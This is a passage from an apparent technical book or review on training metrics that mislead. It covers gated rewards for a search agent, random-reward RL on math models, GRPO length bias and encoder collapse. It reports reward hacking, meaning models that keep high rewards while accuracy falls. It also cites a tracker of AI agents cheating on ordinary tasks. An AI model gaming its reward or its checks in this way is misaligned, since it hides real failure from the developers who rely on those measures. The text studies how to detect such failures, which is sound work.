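### Points for good habits only when the answer is right

Verma's solution was to make the other terms depend on correctness. If *B* is the grounding bonus minus the penalties, the new reward is

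*r* = F1 + *g* × *B*, where *g* = F1 × σ(F1)

and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The multiplier *g*, which Verma calls a gate, is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Here is how it changes the ranking of four invented answers:

| Answer | F1 | *B* | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, good habits | 0 | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
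| Half right, good habits | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Right, poor habits | 1 | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Right, good habits | 1 | +0.5 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

With the plain sum, the wrong answer with good habits scores higher than the right answer with poor habits, so it would get a higher advantage if both were in the same GRPO group. The gate reverses their order. The half-right answer still scores higher than the right one with poor habits, so the gate doesn't always rank the more correct answer higher, but it ensures that a completely wrong answer earns nothing for good habits. Verma preferred a smooth gate to a yes-or-no one because a nearly correct answer can still earn some credit for grounding with a smooth gate.

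The gate has drawbacks. It switches off the penalties along with the bonus, so a completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent made one search or twenty. Elsewhere in the book, Verma recommends keeping penalties for malformed calls and repeated actions outside the gate. The penalties also have to stay moderate, because if *B* falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer scores less than a wrong one. And if the agent almost never gets anything right, the gate stays shut and the agent has nothing to learn from, so Verma suggests training it on good examples first.

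In Verma's comparisons, the gated reward worked better than the plain sum. A run that rewarded F1 alone, without the extra terms, collapsed, and the agent made far too many searches. It is unclear how much accuracy the gate added, because two later tests of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

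### Which curves would have given a warning

| Signal | Legal model | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −0.5 → +1.7 | about 0.50 at step 1,000 |
| A measure that overlaps with the reward | Confidence theater score, 0.84 → 0.98 | Grounding, about 88% at step 1,000 |
| Response length | 136 → 256 tokens | Sharp rise around step 1,302 |
| Share of responses with an answer | 0.900 → 0.109 | Not reported |
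| Accuracy on test questions | 0.500 → 0.072 | 26.8% → 19.9% |

For the legal model, the easiest way to spot the problem was to plot response length against the 256-token limit. Tracking the share of responses that contained an answer would have been more direct. Test accuracy also fell early, from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 on 84 questions, within the first tenth of the run, whereas the true score in the gold-reward experiment rose before it fell. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. Verma suggests treating a KL of about 0.5 as a warning, and by that standard the policy had barely changed.

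Response length would have been a much less useful warning for the search agent, because accuracy had dropped about 300 steps before the responses became too long. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302 in the text, but the book's timeline shows lower accuracy at step 1,000. A test on separate questions was the clearest warning available. Plotting each part of the reward separately might also have helped, since the total can stay steady while F1 falls if the agent gets more reward for grounding or smaller penalties.

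Verma also recommends watching the randomness of the policy's word choices, the spread of rewards within groups, KL, gradient size and the rate of malformed outputs. Verma says these usually give a warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. This helps developers spot instability, but in both of these runs accuracy fell while the reward still looked healthy. Of the five measures, the rate of malformed outputs would have helped most with the legal model, because a missing answer line counts as a formatting error. Developers need to check the answers or read what the agent did to catch an agent that writes well-formatted wrong answers. Verma later built a log of every search, retrieved passage and type of failure for this purpose.

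### How far the two runs generalize

Sahoo and Shenk chose a bad reward on purpose, so their run gives little evidence of how often more sensible rewards fail. It used one model, one seed and one set of weights. The starting model was only slightly better than chance on the questions it answered, so it had little legal skill to lose. The run is most useful as an example of how good a reward curve can look when the reward has no connection to correctness.

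Verma's reward is closer to what a developer might use, but the evidence comes from one practitioner's project, and some of the records are inconsistent. The drop in accuracy and the benefit of the gate both need to be replicated with several seeds and larger tests.

Finished models also exploit the way people score their work, some far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. It gives a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

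## Math training with random rewards: accuracy rises without a useful signal

The legal model and the search agent kept earning high rewards while their accuracy fell. In some math training runs, accuracy on a standard test rose by more than 20 points even though the reward was assigned at random and so carried no information about which answers were correct. A researcher testing a new reward on the same model could easily credit it with a gain that a random reward would also have produced.

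### Rewards that a program can check

Many mathematics problems have one short answer, so a program can extract the model's final answer, compare it with the answer key and give a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no reward model or human raters, and many people assumed it was hard to game. But the checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key.

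Most of these runs use GRPO, which scores each answer against the others for the same prompt. Suppose the program ignores the answers and flips a coin for each one. Each answer is then as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Before clipping, the average update is

E[*A* × ∇ln π(*y*)] = E[*A*] × E[∇ln π(*y*)] = 0,

where *A* is the advantage and ∇ln π(*y*) is the direction that makes answer *y* more likely. The average splits into two because the coin doesn't depend on the answer, and the first part is zero. Single updates still move the model, but in no consistent direction. It doesn't help if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, because most of the penalized ones are then correct too. The training reward stays at about 0.5 whatever the model does, so the only curve that can rise is accuracy.

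### Twenty-one points from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba that many RLVR researchers use. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | +29.1 |
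| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest two reasons why this helped. Many wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to finish with an answer the program could read, so this reward partly worked like the format reward.

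The random reward also raised accuracy when the chance of a reward of 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. When the chance was 0, nothing changed, because every advantage was zero.

Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, training on majority votes and training on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

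The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### A starting score lowered by the prompt

The low starting score probably explains much of the gain. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its usual template, a fixed text around the question with instructions to reason step by step and box the answer. The model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 69.0% with the question alone. This 18.4-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, which took the model to about 71%. In a follow-up post, *Spurious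 Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues similarly report that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4% over the default one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the random-reward experiment and concluded that the apparent gains came largely from the model adapting to the template. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already learned to use the template, gained very little. Shao and colleagues, however, say that their results hold under other prompts. A low starting score also doesn't explain how random rewards could move the model in a useful direction. Researchers have proposed three explanations for this.

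### Clipping and a habit of writing code

GRPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates. To keep the updates small, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a ratio is outside this range, clipping removes the token's contribution to the update if it would move the ratio further out, but keeps it if it would bring the ratio back.

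In a numerical example from Wu and colleagues, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a clipping range of 0.4 to 0.6. If random updates take it above 0.6, only updates that lower it still count, and below 0.4 only updates that raise it do, so on average it stays near 0.5. A token that starts at 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this token down, but it does push it up when it falls below 0.68. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely, even though the rewards are random.

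Shao and colleagues argue that training with random rewards strengthens habits the model already has, and that some of Qwen's habits are useful. Before training, 65% of Qwen's answers contained Python code. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the supposed output as well. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. The training raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

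When Shao and colleagues made the Qwen model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. This is good evidence that code helps Qwen, but more frequent use of code can't explain all of the gain from training with random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had each stayed the same, the extra code would have raised the overall score to only about 59%, which accounts for less than half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another habit that training may have strengthened.

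To test the role of clipping, researchers removed it in three ways. None of these setups produced a robust accuracy gain within 650 steps. But the runs were very unstable, and accuracy could rise or fall by chance depending on the seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping was too weak to teach the model anything.

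The calculation compares only sizes, so it is less convincing than the unclipped runs that improved. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time and averages out to zero, whereas a small bias in a constant direction would accumulate over thousands of answers. The unclipped runs show that a model can gain without clipping, but they don't show that clipping never contributes.

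Chen and colleagues also tracked entropy, which many developers log during training to measure how varied the policy's outputs are. Entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it, and accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds. So a falling entropy curve is weak evidence that a model is getting better.

### Contamination

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question about 2²⁴ and perfect powers and answered it correctly.

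Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete the text of any problem on a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, in May 2025, and it answered only 2% of the problems correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in its training data. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gain from random rewards, because a model may have seen a problem and still solve it by reasoning.

To test why random rewards had raised accuracy, researchers generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes, and trained the model on expressions with five or ten steps. The answers were often long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers. With these rewards, performance improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable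 and gave no reliable gain. With inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues say that this rules out general mathematical ability as the explanation, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. Long arithmetic has no wording to interpret and may leave little room for better habits to help. The model also gave its tokens lower probabilities on the ten-step problems, typically about 0.5. By Wu and colleagues' own account of clipping, random rewards should therefore have had little effect there even if contamination played no part. New word problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a cleaner comparison.

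### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. They measured the harm from random rewards in a group of *G* answers, of which *n* are correct, as the advantage that correct answers should have received minus what they did receive. On average this is

*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*,

with a variance a quarter as large. For 16 answers, the average harm is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Strong models should therefore have steadier accuracy curves, which is what Chen and colleagues saw.

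However, the formula doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The advantage that the correct answers should have received is also *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, so on average random rewards remove all of it, for strong and weak models alike. The formula is symmetric, so the average harm is the same for a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues add a theorem about which kind of wrong reward causes more of the harm, but this doesn't create a positive signal either.

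Their experiments support the idea better than the formula does. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, although ordinary Llama models don't. In an unclipped run, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply after its gradients exploded. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, and even the 7B version didn't improve when they trained it on harder problems.

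This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take it as evidence against contamination as the cause, but they report that both the Llama base model and its teacher model show contamination on MATH-500. The weaker Qwen result is more useful because it suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the effect.

### Looking inside the trained model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization in a Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower values mean better prediction. As training with incorrect rewards continued, perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell while perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo2, both rose. Qwen got better at predicting the answers even as it got worse at predicting the full text,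 as one might expect if it was recalling the answers.

They then took MATH-500 questions that the model had answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it, and restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 86%. But the original model scored 78% on them in this test, despite having got them wrong earlier, so it could evidently answer many of them some of the time.

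A more selective test suppressed 50 units in layer 19 only when a probe detected signs of memorization. The probe fired on 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers, and with the suppression the model got 19 of the 128 wrong. On two sets of newer problems, the probe never fired. This is fairly good evidence that some of the gain depends on memory, although the model still got the other 109 answers right.

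Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath, a set of 272 problems, as contaminated, partly because random and incorrect rewards raised accuracy on it so much. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it could complete only one of them. Either this test misses some kinds of memorization, or accuracy can rise a lot without much memorization.

### Why the dispute is still open

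In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still listed the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations overlap. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how training brings out memorized answers, and a model that has memorized many answers will look strong on the same test. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, left the exact mechanism to later work. Their revised abstract of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation, despite Chen and colleagues' results.

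A better experiment would start with the prompt that gives each model its best score before training, then compare clipped and unclipped training over many seeds, using both old problems and newly written ones of the same kind. For now, the evidence that random rewards bring out abilities or memories the model already had is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of how they do so.

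### When longer answers look like better reasoning

Researchers have also read too much into the length of a model's answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts DeepSeek's report that answer length and performance rose together, and that the model had an "aha moment" when it began to reconsider what it had written. Many people took the rising length curve as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

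Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that was trained to become R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate.

They also found a reason why GRPO might lengthen answers regardless of quality. Its loss divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. Here is an invented group with two wrong answers and two right ones:

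| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token, divided by answer length | Push on each token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Long, wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Short, right | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Long, right | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Both wrong answers should get the same penalty, but each token in the long one gets only a tenth as much as each token in the short one. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones. Dividing by a constant instead, as in the last column, removes the difference.

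Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, does this and also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Response length rose along with reward at first under both methods. It kept rising under ordinary GRPO after reward growth slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the increase. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy.

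Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from length alone. The early rise under both methods also suggests that some of the extra length came with real improvement. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain R1-Zero, so they can say only that the bias may have contributed to its length curve. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

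### What three controls can rule out

A random-reward run measures how much accuracy rises when the reward contains no information. If a new reward does no better, its gain is no evidence that the reward taught the model anything. In the MATH-500 experiment, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, and only that difference might be due to the rewards being correct. The control needs several seeds because random-reward runs vary so much. Beating it doesn't rule out contamination, since a useful reward can also bring out memorized answers. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a routine check, and Gupta and Joshi suggest adding a format-reward run to measure how much a model gains from formatting its answers correctly alone.

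Training a second model family rules out a gain that depends on one family's habits, such as Qwen's use of Python, or on its training data. Few researchers can rule this out, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. Both families' training data may still include the test questions, as the distilled Llama model shows, so a second family doesn't replace a new test.

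If a model improves on a test written after its training data was collected, it can't have memorized the questions, but the gain may still come from better formatting or stronger habits. Yan and colleagues saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the gain came from formatting. New tests are also often small. The 2025 AIME has 30 questions, so a gain of 4.5 percentage points amounts to little more than one question.

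## Representation learning: losses that reach their minimum when the encoder ignores its input

In representation learning, a network can reach the best possible training loss without learning anything. Researchers train an encoder, a network that turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called features, for use in other tasks. Several losses they have tried reach their minimum when the encoder produces the same features for every input.

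### A perfect score for a constant

Labels are expensive, so self-supervised learning creates a training task from unlabelled data. In one common version, a program makes two altered copies of a photo, called views, for example by cropping it in two different places. Training then adjusts the encoder to produce similar features for both views, on the assumption that they show the same thing. To evaluate the encoder, researchers freeze it, train a linear classifier on its features with labelled images, and report the classifier's accuracy.

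Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced a simple method of this kind, called SimSiam. The encoder's outputs for the two views are *z*₁ and *z*₂. A small second network, the predictor, takes each output and tries to predict the other, giving *p*₁ and *p*₂. The loss for one image is

*L* = −½ cos(*p*₁, *z*₂) − ½ cos(*p*₂, *z*₁),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The lowest possible value is −1. An encoder that gives the same output for every image reaches it easily, since the predictor only has to pass that output on. Both cosines are then 1 for every pair of views, but no classifier could use the features to tell a dog from a bridge. Researchers call this complete collapse.

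SimSiam keeps the encoder from becoming constant with a step called stop-gradient. When computing the gradient, the program treats the *z* in each term as fixed, so the update moves the prediction towards the other view's output but not the other way round. This changes the gradient but not the loss formula, so a constant encoder would still reach the minimum loss of −1.

Chen and He trained the same network on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, with and without this step. They tracked the spread of the outputs by scaling each output to length 1, taking the standard deviation of each of the 2,048 entries across images, and averaging the results. The spread is 0 if every output is the same and about 1/√2048, or 0.022, if the outputs are scattered evenly in all directions.

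| | Training loss | Spread of outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | Higher | Near 0.022 | 67.7% |
| Without stop-gradient | Falls quickly to −1 | 0 | 0.1% (chance) |

Anyone who chose between these runs by their loss would have picked the useless one. But that run's loss reached its theoretical minimum, which is strong evidence of collapse, because two crops of a photo often show different things and a useful encoder is unlikely to match them perfectly.

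Low accuracy doesn't show whether a run has collapsed, since Chen and He point out that a run with a diverging loss can also end at chance. When they froze the predictor at random values, accuracy was only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and the run hadn't collapsed. Removing the predictor did cause collapse, because without it stop-gradient only halves the gradient of the symmetrical loss and leaves its direction unchanged.

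Stop-gradient doesn't make collapse impossible either. In *PEIRA*, Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026) analysed a related method that always uses the best linear predictor. They proved that training can settle on useful features, but that total collapse is also stable, so an encoder that gets close enough to a constant stays there. On CIFAR-10, the method was more likely to lose dimensions when the initial outputs were small.

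### Features that fill only a few dimensions

An encoder can also collapse partially, so that its outputs vary along only some of the available directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, found this in SimCLR, a method that pulls the two views of an image together and pushes different images apart. The pushing rules out a constant output, but it did not spread the outputs over every dimension. The singular values of the outputs' covariance matrix measure how much the outputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. After training on ImageNet, a number of the 128 singular values had dropped to zero.

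Jing and colleagues give two causes of dimensional collapse, which they proved for simplified linear networks. If altering an image changes some property more than that property varies between images, training shrinks the weights for it. In networks with more than one layer, each direction in the weights also grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, so weak directions stay weak.

The spread of the outputs can miss partial collapse completely, as an invented example with two-number outputs shows:

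| Outputs | Spread of each number | Shares of the singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Half (1, 1), half (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often | 1 | ½ and ½ | 2 |

The second encoder has the same spread as the third, but its two numbers are copies of each other. The last column is a smooth count of the dimensions in use, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed as a measure of quality that needs no labels. If *pₖ* is the *k*-th singular value of the matrix of outputs divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

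exp(−Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If their shares of the total are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6, because most of the variation is in one direction.

Garrido and colleagues tested effective rank, which takes a couple of minutes to compute, on 110 models trained with five methods. When they chose settings such as the learning rate by the highest effective rank, accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point lower than when they chose them using ImageNet's labels.

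### Where a high rank misleads

Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and some of their full-rank models were degenerate. Effective rank counts the directions in which features vary, whether or not that variation relates to the content of the image. An encoder that assigned every image its own random list of numbers would therefore use all its dimensions and still be useless.

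They also recommend comparing only runs of the same method. One reason, given in *IdEst* (2026), is that the rank can't exceed the number of output dimensions, so a wider network can score higher without being better. People choosing among public models may have to ignore this advice. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested such comparisons across 260 vision models and six datasets, and found a rank correlation between RankMe and linear-classifier accuracy of between 0.09 and 0.46. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the models differed in architecture and training method. The study also applied RankMe to the encoder's own features, whereas RankMe was designed for the outputs of a few extra layers that developers normally discard after training.

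Rank can also mislead within a single run. *LiDAR* (2023) reports that in I-JEPA, a method that predicts the features of one part of an image from another, effective rank rose sharply early in training and then dropped, and accuracy was highest far from the peak in rank. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a text model whose effective rank fell to 1.57 on held-out data while rising to about 500 on the training data. A researcher who measured rank only on training batches would have thought the model was using more dimensions as training continued.

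### An autoencoder that doesn't use its code

Autoencoders, sparse or not, train the encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the input. A constant encoder gives the decoder no information about the input, but a decoder that can get that information elsewhere can still rebuild the input.

This happened with variational autoencoders (VAEs) for text. A VAE's encoder turns a sentence *x* into a probability distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) over codes *z*, and the decoder gives the probability *p*(*x*|*z*) of the sentence given a code drawn from it. Training maximizes

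E[ln *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the KL divergence between the sentence's distribution and a fixed distribution, *p*(*z*), which is the same for all sentences. The total is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the sentence.

Any information the code carries about the sentence increases the second term, the KL term. The encoder can reduce this term to 0 by giving every sentence the distribution *p*(*z*), which makes the code pure noise. With a weak decoder, this would ruin the reconstruction. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) used a strong decoder, a language model that predicts each word from the previous words. This decoder could do nearly as well without the code, and in most of the paper's ordinary training runs the KL term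 went to 0. The total loss still improved as the decoder learned to predict words.

They then made two changes to encourage use of the code. They gradually raised the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1, and they hid some of the previous words from the decoder during training. The table gives the negatives of the terms above, measured on test sentences, so lower is better. In the last two rows, the decoder receives no previous words.

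| Model | Reconstruction cost | KL cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no code | 100 | – | 100 |
| VAE that uses its code | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Language model without previous words | 135 | – | 135 |
| VAE without previous words | 110 | 15 | 125 |

Without these two changes, the VAE reliably matched the plain language model's performance with a KL cost of 0. So the VAE that ignored its code scored slightly better than the one that used it, and choosing by the total would have favoured the wrong model for anyone who wanted sentence codes. (The comparison is a little unfair to the VAE, whose total is only a bound, while the language model's is exact.)

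Plotting the two terms separately reveals the problem, because a KL term of 0 means that the codes contain no information about the sentences. The average KL term is an upper limit on that information. Two nats are enough to distinguish only about seven equally common kinds of sentence (e² ≈ 7), so even the successful VAE used its code very little. A positive KL term doesn't prove that the code is useful, since the encoder could shift the distributions for all sentences away from the prior by the same amount. In the last two rows, the code reduced the reconstruction term from 135 to 110, which is better evidence that it is useful.

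Raising the KL weight during training also makes the loss curve harder to read, because the same model would have a higher weighted loss later in the run. Bowman and colleagues instead plotted the unweighted KL term, which typically rose sharply while the KL weight was low, dropped as the penalty took effect, and then slowly rose again.

### Details hidden in a map

A network can also satisfy a reconstruction loss by keeping the information in a form nobody wanted. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. One network, *F*, turns aerial photos into maps, and another, *G*, turns maps into aerial photos. Two further networks check that the results look real. A reconstruction loss,

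‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖,

requires that a photo *x* turned into a map and back comes out the same, and likewise for a map *y*. The idea is that this forces the map to show what is really in the photo.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photos and 1,000 maps and found that it reconstructed the photos too accurately. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but *G*, the network that turns maps back into photos, restored every dot. An ordinary map doesn't show the colour of roofs or the position of each tree, so *G* must have been getting those details from something other than the map's visible features.

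Increasing the local contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in the apparently empty parts of the generated maps. Adding random noise of only about three brightness levels out of 256 to the maps changed the reconstructed photo almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so *G* relied mostly on the fine pattern and hardly at all on the visible map.

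This is the opposite of collapse, because the map contained too much information about the photo. But the reconstruction loss had the same weakness as SimSiam's loss. The kind of solution the researchers wanted couldn't reach its lowest values, because a photo can't be reconstructed exactly from a real map. In both cases, it would have helped to estimate before training how low a good solution's loss could be.

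### Building a loss that tracks usefulness

These failures suggest designing a loss that a useless encoder can't minimize. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, tried to do this for methods that pull views together. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, the family to which I-JEPA belongs.) Their loss is

*L* = (1 − *λ*) × prediction loss + *λ* × SIGReg.

The prediction loss is the squared distance between each view's features and the average features of the image's main views. SIGReg penalizes features whose distribution differs from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. It projects a batch of features onto many random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard normal distribution. A constant encoder still has a prediction loss of 0, but its projections onto any given direction all fall on one point, so SIGReg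 is large. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the Gaussian is the best target when the later tasks are unknown, because any other shape does worse on some of them.

The LeJEPA paper reports that in earlier JEPA models the loss was a poor guide to performance and sometimes didn't even fall steadily. With LeJEPA, the rank correlation between low training loss and high accuracy was about 85% across runs with different settings. Dividing the loss by *λ*^0.4, where *λ* is the weight on the SIGReg term, raised the correlation to nearly 99%. Some correction of this kind makes sense because *λ* changes the scale of the loss. A hypothetical encoder with a prediction loss of 0.2 and a SIGReg loss of 1 has a total loss of 0.216 at *λ* = 0.02 and 0.28 at *λ* = 0.1. But the exponent comes from comparing losses with measured accuracies, so researchers without labels have to trust that 0.4 also suits their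 data.

#### Does the regularizer catch collapse?

SIGReg prevents complete collapse. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), an encoder trained without it had a spread of 0.000 and a classification accuracy of 31.3%, below the 54.1% of an encoder with frozen random weights. With SIGReg, accuracy was about 60%. In forecasting, however, the trained encoders did worse than the random one on all five datasets, although their spread and effective rank showed no sign of collapse.

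Partial collapse is harder for SIGReg to detect. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 feature vectors that filled only some of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The test inside SIGReg accepted as isotropic all the batches that filled 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled 32.

They explain this by comparing two quantities. If features fill *r* of *d* dimensions evenly, their variance differs from one random direction to another, and the variance of those differences is

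2(*d* − *r*)/(*r*(*d* + 2)).

For 48 of 64 dimensions this is about 0.010. Sampling noise in a batch of *n* contributes about 2/*n*, or 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the two are hard to tell apart. Using more random directions changes neither number. A batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002, and at that size the test did reject the collapsed batches.

Das and Chaudhari optimized these batches to fool SIGReg, so they were a worst case. But they found that real LeJEPA features also used far fewer than *d* dimensions throughout training. They argue that this isn't entirely bad. The feature vectors of ambiguous images tend to be shorter, which a true isotropic Gaussian wouldn't allow because a vector's length would be independent of its direction. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length, direction and the dependence between the two. Accuracy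 rose from 78.9% to 80.0%, and dropping the penalty on dependence raised it to 81.0%. If they are right, a lower SIGReg isn't always better, which weakens the reason for expecting the total loss to track how useful the features are.

Giving SIGReg too much weight can also do harm that doesn't show up in its own measures. In *LeAVJEPA* (2026), which applies the method to video with sound, raising the weight *λ* from 0.05 to 0.10 left the spread of the features almost unchanged but made accuracy much worse. The prediction loss was far higher, so plotting the two terms separately would have shown the problem, as it did for the VAE.

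#### A test within single runs

Balestriero and LeCun's correlations compare runs with different settings. They don't show whether a researcher can use the loss to detect an encoder getting worse within a single run, as some do late in training. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested this with generated images whose contents were known exactly. Two numbers set the shape of a pattern in each image, and a third, called energy, set its overall brightness. Kakati trained small encoders with a simplified version of LeJEPA and measured at each checkpoint how accurately linear readouts could recover the three numbers from the features.

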